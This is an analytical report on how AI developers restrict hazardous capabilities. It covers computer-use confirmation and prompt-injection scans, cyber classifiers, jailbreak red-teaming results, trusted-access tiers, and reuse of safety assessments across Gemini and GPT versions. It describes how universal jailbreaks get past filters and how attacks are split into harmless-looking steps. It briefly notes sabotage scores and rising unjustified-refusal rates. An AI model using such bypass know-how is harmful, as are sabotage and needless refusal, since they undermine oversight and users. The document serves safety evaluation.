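Developers can easily make the mistake of building an agent that ignores the verdict. In the step-by-step sample in Google's guide, the code that carries out clicks never checks whether Google has asked for confirmation. A separate example near the end adds the check, but its placeholder function prints the reason for the request and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. An experienced programmer will see that the function is unfinished, but someone in a hurry may copy it unchanged.

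The samples are more helpful with the scan for hidden instructions. Google turns it on in the complete program, so developers who copy that program get the protection, but those who start from the shortest example on the page do not. The scan is also limited to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models, while the guide still offers the older Gemini 3 Flash preview for computer use.

### Leaving the choice to developers

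Developers know things about a task that Google doesn't. A company that uses an agent to test its own shop, with invented customers on a closed network, has no reason to approve every fake purchase. A hospital may want a person to approve every change to a record, including changes that Google would allow. In a paper on agent security, Google argued that fixed restrictions lack the context versatile agents need and can make those agents less useful. It also warned that the model's own judgement is not enough, because attackers can manipulate it.

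False alarms are another reason to leave the scan off. Google's scan checks screenshots, and a long task can involve many. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task in the OSWorld 2.0 tests. If a scan wrongly stopped 1% of harmless screenshots, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 62% of tasks with 95 screenshots. At 0.1%, it would interrupt about 9%. Google's guide gives no false-alarm rate, so developers have to find out for themselves whether the scan is practical.

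The developers who most need a safeguard may be the least likely to turn it on. A careless company leaves the default settings alone instead of reading the guide, setting up an isolated machine and limiting the agent to approved websites. The harm from an attack also falls largely on people who had no say in those settings, such as the customer whose data the agent sends away or the colleagues who get a fraudulent message from a familiar address.

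Google makes different choices when it runs the agent itself. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes Google's protections for tasks in its Gemini product, such as finding out why an electricity bill was so high. The agent works on an isolated machine in Google's cloud. Separate classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the agent uses them. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every attack, so fixed rules also limit which links the agent can open. Another system checks proposed actions and is designed to require the user's explicit approval for high-impact ones. The user takes over the browser for some sensitive steps.

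Google has a second model check each action taken by the agent in its Chrome browser. The second model never sees untrusted web content, so a hidden instruction can't reach it directly. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. Google says the main model is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it has to read the pages. A model that a developer calls through the API also has to read them.

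The comparison is not entirely fair, because Google controls the whole system in its own products but only part of it when a developer supplies the machine. Google can't make a developer use an isolated computer. But it already receives the screenshots, so it could scan them by default and let developers turn the scan off.

The case for letting developers control confirmation is stronger than the case for letting them control the scan. Which actions need a person's approval depends on the task, and the developer is often the best judge. Hardly any task requires an agent to obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and the few developers who need this, such as security researchers, could turn the scan off. Whether it should be on for everyone else depends mainly on how often it stops harmless work and how many attacks it misses. Google is in the best position to publish both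 figures.

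## Restricting access when the capability sits in the general model

A company can withhold a separate model, but to restrict one ability inside a general model, it has to switch off a tool, filter requests, or allow the ability only for some accounts.

| Method | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a separate model | All use by people without permission | Other models may have the same ability |
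| Switching off a tool | Use of the official tool | The skill remains, and customers can build a substitute |
| Filtering requests | Requests and answers that the filter recognises as dangerous | Disguised requests get through, and honest work gets blocked |
| Permissions by account | Use by people the company has not approved | Criminals can deceive the company or take over an approved account |

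All of these methods are hard to apply to hacking because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who plans to break in.

### Switching off a tool

Restrictions on a tool work best when the developer runs the tool. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent runs in an isolated container on the company's servers, with network access off by default. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), users said they understood the risks of internet access and wanted to decide for themselves. OpenAI now lets them allow access to selected sites or the whole internet for each project. The default protects users from hidden instructions and leaked data, but it does little to stop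 a user who wants to attack someone, because that user can turn on network access too.

The developer has even less control if the customer runs the tool, because the customer can replace the official tool with custom functions, as Google's testers did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most useful tool for hacking is usually a command line, which honest programmers also need.

### Filters on a coding model

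OpenAI first applied its safeguards for "High" cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out after the model became the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests.

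OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and to give only limited help with risky work that could serve either attack or defence. It also added two filters outside the model. A fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assesses how dangerous the flagged content is.

OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains that these checks worked mostly at the account level. A developer flagged by mistake could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the company's identity-checking programme.

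OpenAI tested the reasoning filter on difficult examples that its security experts had labelled:

| What the filter judged | Dangerous items it caught | Flagged items that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three out of four answers the filter flagged were therefore acceptable. OpenAI accepted false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests. Some of the examples had fooled an earlier version of the filter, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

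The monitoring also covers tool calls, but OpenAI gave no figures for them. Tool calls may be harder to judge when a model operates a computer, since a filter without access to the screen has no information about what a click at x = 450, y = 120 selects.

Before release, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards on many topics. They found six that worked on all six of OpenAI's test requests and 14 that worked on some of them. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 dangerous prompts or answers that the filter had missed. OpenAI concluded that bypassing the filter took a lot of effort.

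The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of requests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, because 1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ is about 0.78.

An attacker who needs 200 attempts is easier to notice than one who needs a single attempt. OpenAI counts flagged requests for each account and can warn, restrict or ban the user, which partly makes up for the filter's weakness. This monitoring helps less against someone who splits an attack into many small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks and describes it as under-studied.

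Filters are also weakest against the most skilled people. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled testers found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups reported none. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that company frameworks focus mainly on attackers with little skill. These frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

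### Changes for the general public

For GPT-5.4, which followed a month later, OpenAI kept the same description of likely attackers and the same two-stage monitoring. The model was not clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex. It succeeded in one fewer of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks but did better on Irregular's longer scenarios. The biggest difference was that OpenAI now had to apply these safeguards to a model that people also used for ordinary conversation and office work.

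OpenAI stopped moving people to a weaker model for cybersecurity reasons and began blocking individual messages instead. It had already planned to rely less on account-level checks because Trusted Access did not suit everyone. The change also makes sense for a general model, because a false alarm that moves a whole account to a weaker model may give the user worse help with everything else, while a blocked message affects only one request.

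Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests. OpenAI blocks high-risk messages from these customers unless they have joined the identity-checking programme. For customers whose data it does keep, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on action against the account afterwards.

OpenAI does not explain this difference, but the likely reason is that it cannot review records it never kept. Oddly, this means an ordinary user may receive a dangerous answer that OpenAI would have blocked for a business customer, and banning the user later does not take the answer back.

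OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 to make fewer unjustified refusals. On difficult requests from real users, 97.8% of its responses met the company's cyber rules, up from 96.6% for GPT-5.2. On requests OpenAI created to cover rarer situations, the rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7%.

Many people use a general model through another company's product. OpenAI lets these companies attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI knows less about who made a request.

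The gap in capability between High and lower-rated models can also be small. Later in March, OpenAI rated the smaller GPT-5.4 mini below High in cybersecurity. It solved 81.3% of professional-level hacking challenges, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and scored 83.3% on a test of attacks on web applications, compared with 86.3%. OpenAI requires strong results on three tests for a High rating but published only these two for the small model, so it may have done much worse on the third, which uses simulated networks. Still, someone whom OpenAI blocks from using GPT-5.4 could get a model with similar scores on the published tests.

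### Permissions for verified users

The identity-checking programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets verified defenders do work that the filters would otherwise interrupt. Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies can apply for a whole team. By May 2026 there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites:

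| Level | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Write a program that exploits the flaw | Refuses, and offers safer help such as a tool that checks for affected versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | The same | Writes the program and a vulnerable practice server to test it on |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Try the program on a live website | Refuses, and offers to help check the user's own systems |
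| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The same | Builds the attack and tests it on the practice server |

OpenAI chose these examples, so they show the behavior it wants at each level, but not how reliably it gets that behavior. Nothing in the last example indicates that the model checked who owned the website. OpenAI instead relies on vetting and monitoring the customer. It acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission.

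These permissions fail if the wrong person holds the account. OpenAI lists several ways this could happen: a criminal could pass the vetting, the identity-verification company could make a mistake, or a banned user could return under a new name. An attacker could also take over an honest defender's account. Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protections.

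Approved companies are not allowed to pass their access on to customers. OpenAI also tells companies that use the same account for internal security work and public products to consult OpenAI before applying. Without these precautions, strangers could get a company's permissions through an ordinary chatbot on its website.

OpenAI has also restricted some cyber features of its newest general model, GPT-6 Astra.

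### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for approved users, and its safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered Mythos only to certain organisations in the United States.

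Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 reroutes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also reroutes some attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. OpenAI had dropped this kind of rerouting for cybersecurity three months earlier. Anthropic's version still gives the user an answer, but the protection depends on Opus 4.8 being too weak to help with the dangerous request.

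Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. This makes it easy to offer both Fable and Mythos, and tests of the underlying model's capability apply to both. But a user who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved Mythos users, and anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the safeguards.

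OpenAI's privileged models are also trained differently from its public ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber refused less and had new skills, including analyzing compiled programs without their source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Testing the general GPT-5.4 would not cover those skills.

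### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

On 21 July 2026, Google made two general models with built-in computer use, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, widely available. Its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, also introduced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that Google would offer only to governments and trusted partners. Google had further trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to find, confirm and repair security flaws. Partners would use the specialised model inside CodeMender, Google's code security agent.

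Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, reported several comparisons. One used V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gave each model a fixed number of runs:

| Model | Confirmed security issues found in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

The specialised model found 17% more issues than the general one, including ten that neither of the other models found. Some of the extra findings could be due to chance, because Popa and Flynn do not report repeating the comparison. The general model must also have found at least two issues that the specialised one missed, because it found 47 and only 45 of the specialised model's issues turned up in the other models' results.

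The specialised model "significantly surpassed" both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash in a harder test by Google's Big Sleep team, which looks for serious flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. The model also did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash at checking new changes to Chrome's code. Popa and Flynn's text gives no scores for either test.

Google's security staff also used the specialised model on the company's own systems. Within two hours, it found flaws in public services that would let an attacker run code on Google's machines. It also found a memory flaw in a sensitive service and wrote an attack that worked every time despite two standard defences. The published account includes no general model attempting the same work, so it doesn't show how much the tuning contributed.

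In all of these tests except the public benchmark CyberGym, Google ran the specialised model without safety guardrails. Popa and Flynn do not say whether the general models also ran without them. If the general models had guardrails, refusals could explain part of the gap. In the Chrome test, Google left out competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused to do the task.

Google does not appear to have published a model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Its launch post refers readers to cards for the two general models but not for this one. In the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind concluded after extra cybersecurity tests that the general model was below the Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity. Google published no such conclusion for the specialised model.

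Under Google's framework, the specialised model would probably count as a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its better results may have been enough to warrant a reassessment. Google may have reassessed it privately or decided that limited access kept the risk acceptable.

### What the tuning shows about the general model

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is evidence that tests of a general model can miss some of its potential. Evaluators usually elicit capabilities with better instructions and tools, but further training can bring out more. Google used the same base model for both versions, so newer pre-training does not explain Cyber's improvement over Gemini 3.5 Flash.

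It is less clear that the general model already had the ability in some hidden form. Google drew on a database of more than 700,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and over ten years of results from its automated bug-finding service, and the tuned model may have learned new techniques from this material. The comparison can't separate new learning from better use of what the model had already learned, though the difference would matter little to the victim of an attack that used the tuned model.

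The result also doesn't show that an outsider could do the same. Google has the weights, data and staff to tune the model, while an ordinary customer can do only what Google's service allows. Someone who stole the weights would be in a stronger position than a customer, as would anyone working with a model whose developer had published its weights.

Outsiders can more easily copy another part of Google's method, which is running the model repeatedly. For its CyberGym result, CodeMender called the specialised model up to five times and combined the findings into one report. Customers can also run a general model several times, and Google is offering CodeMender's basic features with its public models. Reviewers should therefore test repeated runs of the general model as something attackers can already do, and treat tuning as a separate question about what attackers could do if they had the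 weights.

### Which versions a review must test

Reviewers need at least one version of the model with its safeguards off, like the one OpenAI gave SecureBio for ChatGPT agent, because refusals can affect whether a model appears to cross a threshold. On a set of difficult biology questions, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, below the experts' joint score of 80%, but it would score 83.8% if refusals, cautious partial answers and cases of cheating counted as correct. For the abilities that worry them most, developers should also test a fine-tuned version, particularly if they plan to publish the weights.

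The public version needs its own tests because its safeguards determine how much of that ability the public can use. Reviewers should try to bypass these safeguards in every form of the system available to customers, including accounts with and without data retention and sessions where the model operates a screen. They should measure how much legitimate work the filters block and how many attacks get through. If the system hands risky requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, reviewers should test that model too.

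Tests of the privileged version should assume that a criminal has obtained an approved account. Reviewers need to find out what the model still refuses, how soon the company would notice the misuse, and whether it could cut off access in time. If the version differs only in the safeguards around the model, as Mythos does, reviewers can reuse capability results for the underlying model. If it has had further training, as GPT-5.4-Cyber and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber have, they need to measure its capabilities again.

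A developer's own staff may also have privileged access, often before anyone outside the company. In February, OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The monitoring ran separately from the model's work, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prevent harm.

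## Carrying safety findings from one model version to the next

Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google released five general models in its Flash series, not counting the smaller Flash-Lite versions. It published a full assessment of severe risks for only one, Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each of the other four, it relied on a reference model, a fully assessed model whose results a developer reuses to justify releasing another.

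A full assessment requires weapons specialists, outside testers and long agent runs, so repeating it for every small update would be wasteful. But an update to a general model can change its coding, web research and computer use at once and by different amounts, so it is harder to show that little has changed than it was for a model that did only one job.

### Google's two-part test

Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google repeats its full assessment (a "critical capability assessment") for a later version of a model only if two conditions both hold:

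1. **Capability:** the version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. **Justification:** Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

A version that writes better legal briefs might meet the capability condition but not the justification condition, while one that is much better at breaking into servers could meet both.

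After each round of post-training, Google looks at where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input it takes, and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities to decide whether a gain matters for safety. It can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible people at the company accept the remaining risk.

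The justification condition is new. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), written under version 3 of the framework, describes a rule that required another assessment whenever a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A model must now also meet the justification condition, so on paper Google has to reassess fewer versions.

Google gives no number for a "material" increase, and the justification condition depends on what the company believes. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, discusses this weakness in the frontierrisk post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The post welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions, but finds that the framework relies on internal judgement and that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams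 disagree.

### The Flash series

Google's cards show how the company has applied these rules:

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the severe-risk conclusion | Extra tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Its own full assessment | – |
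| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) makes the simplest argument. Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any Critical Capability Level, so Flash was unlikely to reach one either. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but this barely weakens the argument, because Pro was still below the critical level and Flash should be too.

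This assumes that a model that is weaker overall is also weaker in each dangerous field, which isn't always true. In February 2026, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on reasoning. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, after accounting for the cost of computation, the model did considerably worse at cyber tasks in this mode than without it.

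Google DeepMind could not use the same argument in May, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro in only some areas. It scored higher on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks with outside tools (83.6% versus 78.2%), but lower on the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam (40.2% versus 44.4%). The company argued instead that the new model had no material gains "with respect to Frontier Safety". It used nearly the same words for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July.

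Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash separately on Gemini 3 Pro, then built 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, so 3.1 Pro was not an ancestor of any of these Flash models. The models probably have similar knowledge because of their common origin, but each line then had its own further training, and the Flash line ended up better at agent work.

### The safety buffer

Arguing that a new model is only slightly better than the last one requires some room for error. Google DeepMind gets this from the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, which it calls a "safety buffer". In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation and AI research but not for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind had no buffer for cyberattacks, so it ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Both models stayed below the critical level, although their model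 cards give no scores.

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no Critical Capability Level. For weapons, the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level worked as intended, because the February model was below the alert threshold and its August successor was above it but still below the critical level.

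Google published no weapons test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, so nobody outside the company can tell when the Flash line crossed the alert threshold for weapons. 3.6 Flash may already have been above it. On LABBench2, a test of real-world biology research tasks, it scored 76.1%, compared with 82.1% for 3.7 Flash.

The buffer also depends on how often Google repeats the full assessment. Google DeepMind describes a fixed schedule, with extra tests when it detects a significant jump. But the published assessments of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro came three months apart, and the assessment of 3.7 Flash followed almost six months later. Google may have run others without publishing them. If not, the same buffer had to cover almost twice as long a period.

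In this series, the case for carrying safety findings forward is weakest for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released it 20 days after the card for 3.7 Flash and concluded from the older model's results that the new one was unlikely to reach any critical level. By then, no buffer remained below the critical level in two fields, weapons and cyber. Google DeepMind had cited the loss of the buffer in cyber alone as the reason for extra tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but the card for 3.8 Flash mentions no extra tests.

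There may be a good explanation, since three weeks is a short time and Google may have run its lighter tests and found nothing worth reporting. The framework also lets Google move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but proves to be far from the critical level. Whatever the explanation, readers of the card have to take the conclusion on trust.

A published cyber result would have been especially useful because Google introduced a specialised version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, in the same announcement. Google said its cloud security researchers had used that model to find a critical flaw in under two hours, and that such work usually takes months. This does not contradict the card, because the claim concerns a different model and Google did not compare that model with 3.7 Flash. But it shows how much may depend on a judgement that the general model had not materially improved in cyber.

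Safety findings are also harder to carry forward when the framework changes. In April 2026, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own situation. Google had assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro two months before adding these levels, so the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash contain conclusions only about Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind reported results against the tracked levels for 3.7 Flash, which reached neither.

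The alert thresholds have also changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for weapons in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it later that year. Google DeepMind had meanwhile revised its method to estimate real-world harm more directly, so the two results don't show that the newer model was less dangerous.

### Was Gemini 3.6 Flash materially better?

The card for Gemini 3.6 Flash contains the best evidence against its own conclusion. Google DeepMind lists these scores for the model and its reference model:

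| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro (reference) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 76.2% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 63.9% | 21.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 12% | 49% | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks) | 54.2% | 58.7% | 4.5 |
| CharXiv Reasoning, no tools (charts) | 83.3% | 85.2% | 1.9 |

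These gains are hard to call immaterial in the ordinary sense. The model completed four times as many of the long programming tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, where scores are already high, its failure rate fell by more than a quarter, from 23.8% to 17.0%.

Google's reasoning is that a gain should lead to a full assessment only if it matters in the fields the framework covers. This limit is sensible, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes in a spreadsheet is not necessarily closer to helping anyone build a weapon. If every general improvement led to a full assessment, Google would have to assess nearly every version, and its specialists would have less time to develop better tests.

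This argument is strongest in cyber, where Google DeepMind ran new tests instead of inferring the answer from general scores. It is much weaker in AI research, because MLE-Bench measures an ability that the framework is meant to track. The benchmark uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. OpenAI uses 30 of these competitions to help judge whether its own models are approaching a High rating in AI self-improvement.

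For AI research, Google DeepMind normally relies on a different benchmark, RE-Bench, which compares a model's work with that of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 times the human score, which was below the alert threshold. In one task, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. The card for 3.6 Flash does not include an RE-Bench score, so readers cannot tell how a 21-point gain on MLE-Bench fits with the finding of no material increase.

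Google's conclusion was still probably correct. Three weeks later, Google fully assessed the more capable 3.7 Flash and found it below the alert threshold for AI research, because the model could not link individual coding tasks into a complete research project without help. 3.6 Flash is unlikely to have been closer to the threshold. But this evidence came after Google had released 3.6 Flash.

Screen control does not belong to any single risk field, and the framework has no critical level for it. But Google writes that risk assessment has to cover abilities that cut across the fields, including agency and tool use. By that standard, when a model improves at computer use, Google has to assess whether the gain would help someone carry out an attack, even if it was measured on the office tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

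The cards merge the two conditions into one, which is part of the problem. A clearer card would treat them separately. It could state that 3.6 Flash was materially better at programming and computer use, then list, for each field, the tests showing that this improvement did not undermine the case for release.

### Drift and the choice of comparison

Small improvements can add up to a large one without any single version standing out. Suppose that a developer repeats its full assessment when a score rises by at least 10 points, and that each version gains six. The developer fully assesses version 1:

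| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | – |
| 2 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 62 | 6 | 12: assess again |
| 4 | 68 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 74 | 6 | 12: assess again |

If each version scores six points higher than the one before and a 10-point gain triggers an assessment, a developer that compares only consecutive versions will never trigger one, even though version 5 is 24 points better than version 1. If the developer compares each version with the last one it assessed, the second step triggers an assessment because the gain has reached 12 points. In general, a steady gain of g points per step reaches a trigger of T points after T/g steps, rounded up.

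Google measures change "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", which is the safer comparison. The severe-risk section of the 3.6 Flash card follows this rule by comparing the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of 3.5 Flash. On OSWorld-Verified, 3.6 Flash gained 4.6 points over 3.5 Flash but 6.8 over 3.1 Pro. If a five-point gain triggered another assessment, only the comparison with 3.1 Pro would have led to one.

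Google does not follow this rule for everyday safety. Its cards compare each Flash model's unsafe answers and refusals with those of the model just before it. The rate of unjustified refusals has risen every time since 3 Flash, by 0.8 points, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1. Each increase is small, and Google describes the rate as low in every card, but together they come to about three points. That sum is only a rough guide, since Google changes its tests between cards and warns against comparing them. Excessive refusals are inconvenient rather than dangerous, but a slow rise in unsafe answers would be just as easy to miss.

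Even comparison with a fixed reference model can go wrong if the reference model's score changes. In its May card, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 70.3% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of work in a command line. In July it gave the same model 73.8% on the same version of the test. The score for 3.5 Flash stayed at 76.2%, so its lead shrank from 5.9 points to 2.4 without any announced change to either model. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference in either card. A developer can guard against this by keeping the old model available and rerunning it alongside the new one with the same harness and limits.

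A developer also needs scores for both models on the same benchmark. Google's move from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0 in August ended the series of scores used to compare the newer Flash models with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This break mattered less because the full assessment of 3.7 Flash provided a new reference model in the same month.

### A tool that arrives between versions

Google's two-part test applies to new versions of a model, but Google added the computer-use tool to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 24 June 2026 without releasing a new version. Google DeepMind also did not update the model card from 19 May.

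In May, Google DeepMind judged that 3.5 Flash was not materially better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then it had OSWorld-Verified scores for both models, 78.4% for 3.5 Flash and 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the computer-use tool itself added no skill, there was little reason to repeat that comparison in June.

But the comparison is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro cover weapons information, cyber challenges, persuasion, AI research and the ability to evade oversight. Google DeepMind's summary does not mention a test in which the model worked through a screen. A score on office tasks shows how well a model can operate a computer, but not what a criminal could do with the model. If nobody tested the reference model for such misuse, there is no result to carry over to 3.5 Flash.

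The tool also added features that did not exist in May, such as settings that let developers switch off some safety policies. It made screen control available to people who could not have built their own harness. Google could have tested these changes in June without repeating its weapons assessment and added the results to the card under a new date.

Google's cards allow for such updates. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.4 card in April, seven weeks after release, with revised results on monitoring the model's reasoning. It also announced that it would drop two of the tests from future cards until it had fixed problems with their grading.

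Customers face this problem too. When Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October, it routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested its travel agent on 3.5 Flash would then be running the agent on a different model from the one used in its tests.

### The mixed descent of GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 has more than one predecessor. OpenAI named GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison because it had not released a GPT-5.3 Thinking. It based GPT-5.4's cyber safeguards on those of its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The biological safeguards date back to GPT-5.

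The choice of predecessor can reverse the apparent direction of change. OpenAI tested the models on 15 simulated network attacks and counted an attack as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials:

| Model | Solved, of 15 | Solved, of the 11 with results for every model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | 10 |

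GPT-5.4 was much better at these attacks than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but level with or slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI listed both comparisons, and readers need both to see how much stronger the general line had become and that most of the improvement had already arrived with the coding model, rather than suddenly with GPT-5.4.

Outside tests showed the same pattern. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.4 an average score of 0.56 for its ability to sabotage work, similar to GPT-5.2's score but well below GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88.

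The table also doesn't show that GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the weaker models, solved an attack called Leaked Token that both of its stronger successors failed. This could be luck, since there were only 16 trials. Still, a reviewer who looks only at the newest model can underestimate what the family can do. Together, the four models solved 13 of the 15 attacks.

When a general model absorbs a specialised one, each of its abilities is best compared with the strongest earlier model for that ability. For hacking, that was GPT-5.3-Codex. This comparison isn't always available. OpenAI found GPT-5.4 significantly better than the other models on MLE-Bench, but had no score for GPT-5.3-Codex because of technical problems. The last published test of autonomous replication through a screen was of Operator in January 2025, which is too old to be much evidence about GPT-5.4.

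OpenAI also reused anonymised conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking to test GPT-5.4. It had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each conversation, then checked the replies for harmful content and deception. This is a good way to predict how a new model will behave in familiar situations, but it is less useful for a new ability. GPT-5.2 lacked native computer use, so its conversations can't have contained many sessions like those that GPT-5.4 made possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to recreate all the conditions in which people use a model.

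Developers also carry results over within a single release, from an earlier version of the model to the final one. Irregular and Apollo Research tested near-final versions of GPT-5.4. Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, checked that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a few extra tests as a precaution. Outside testers need time before a launch, so some gap between the tested and released versions is hard to avoid. It becomes a problem if the developer adds a tool or changes the safeguards in between.

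### Gemini 4 Argon and the next reference model

Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon, its first Gemini 4 model, in its own right. The October 2026 report has separate assessments for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, along with sections on how Google drew out the model's abilities, what outside testers did, and how well the safeguards resisted attack. Google's rule requires this for a new frontier model, and it makes Argon the likely reference model for later Gemini 4 models.

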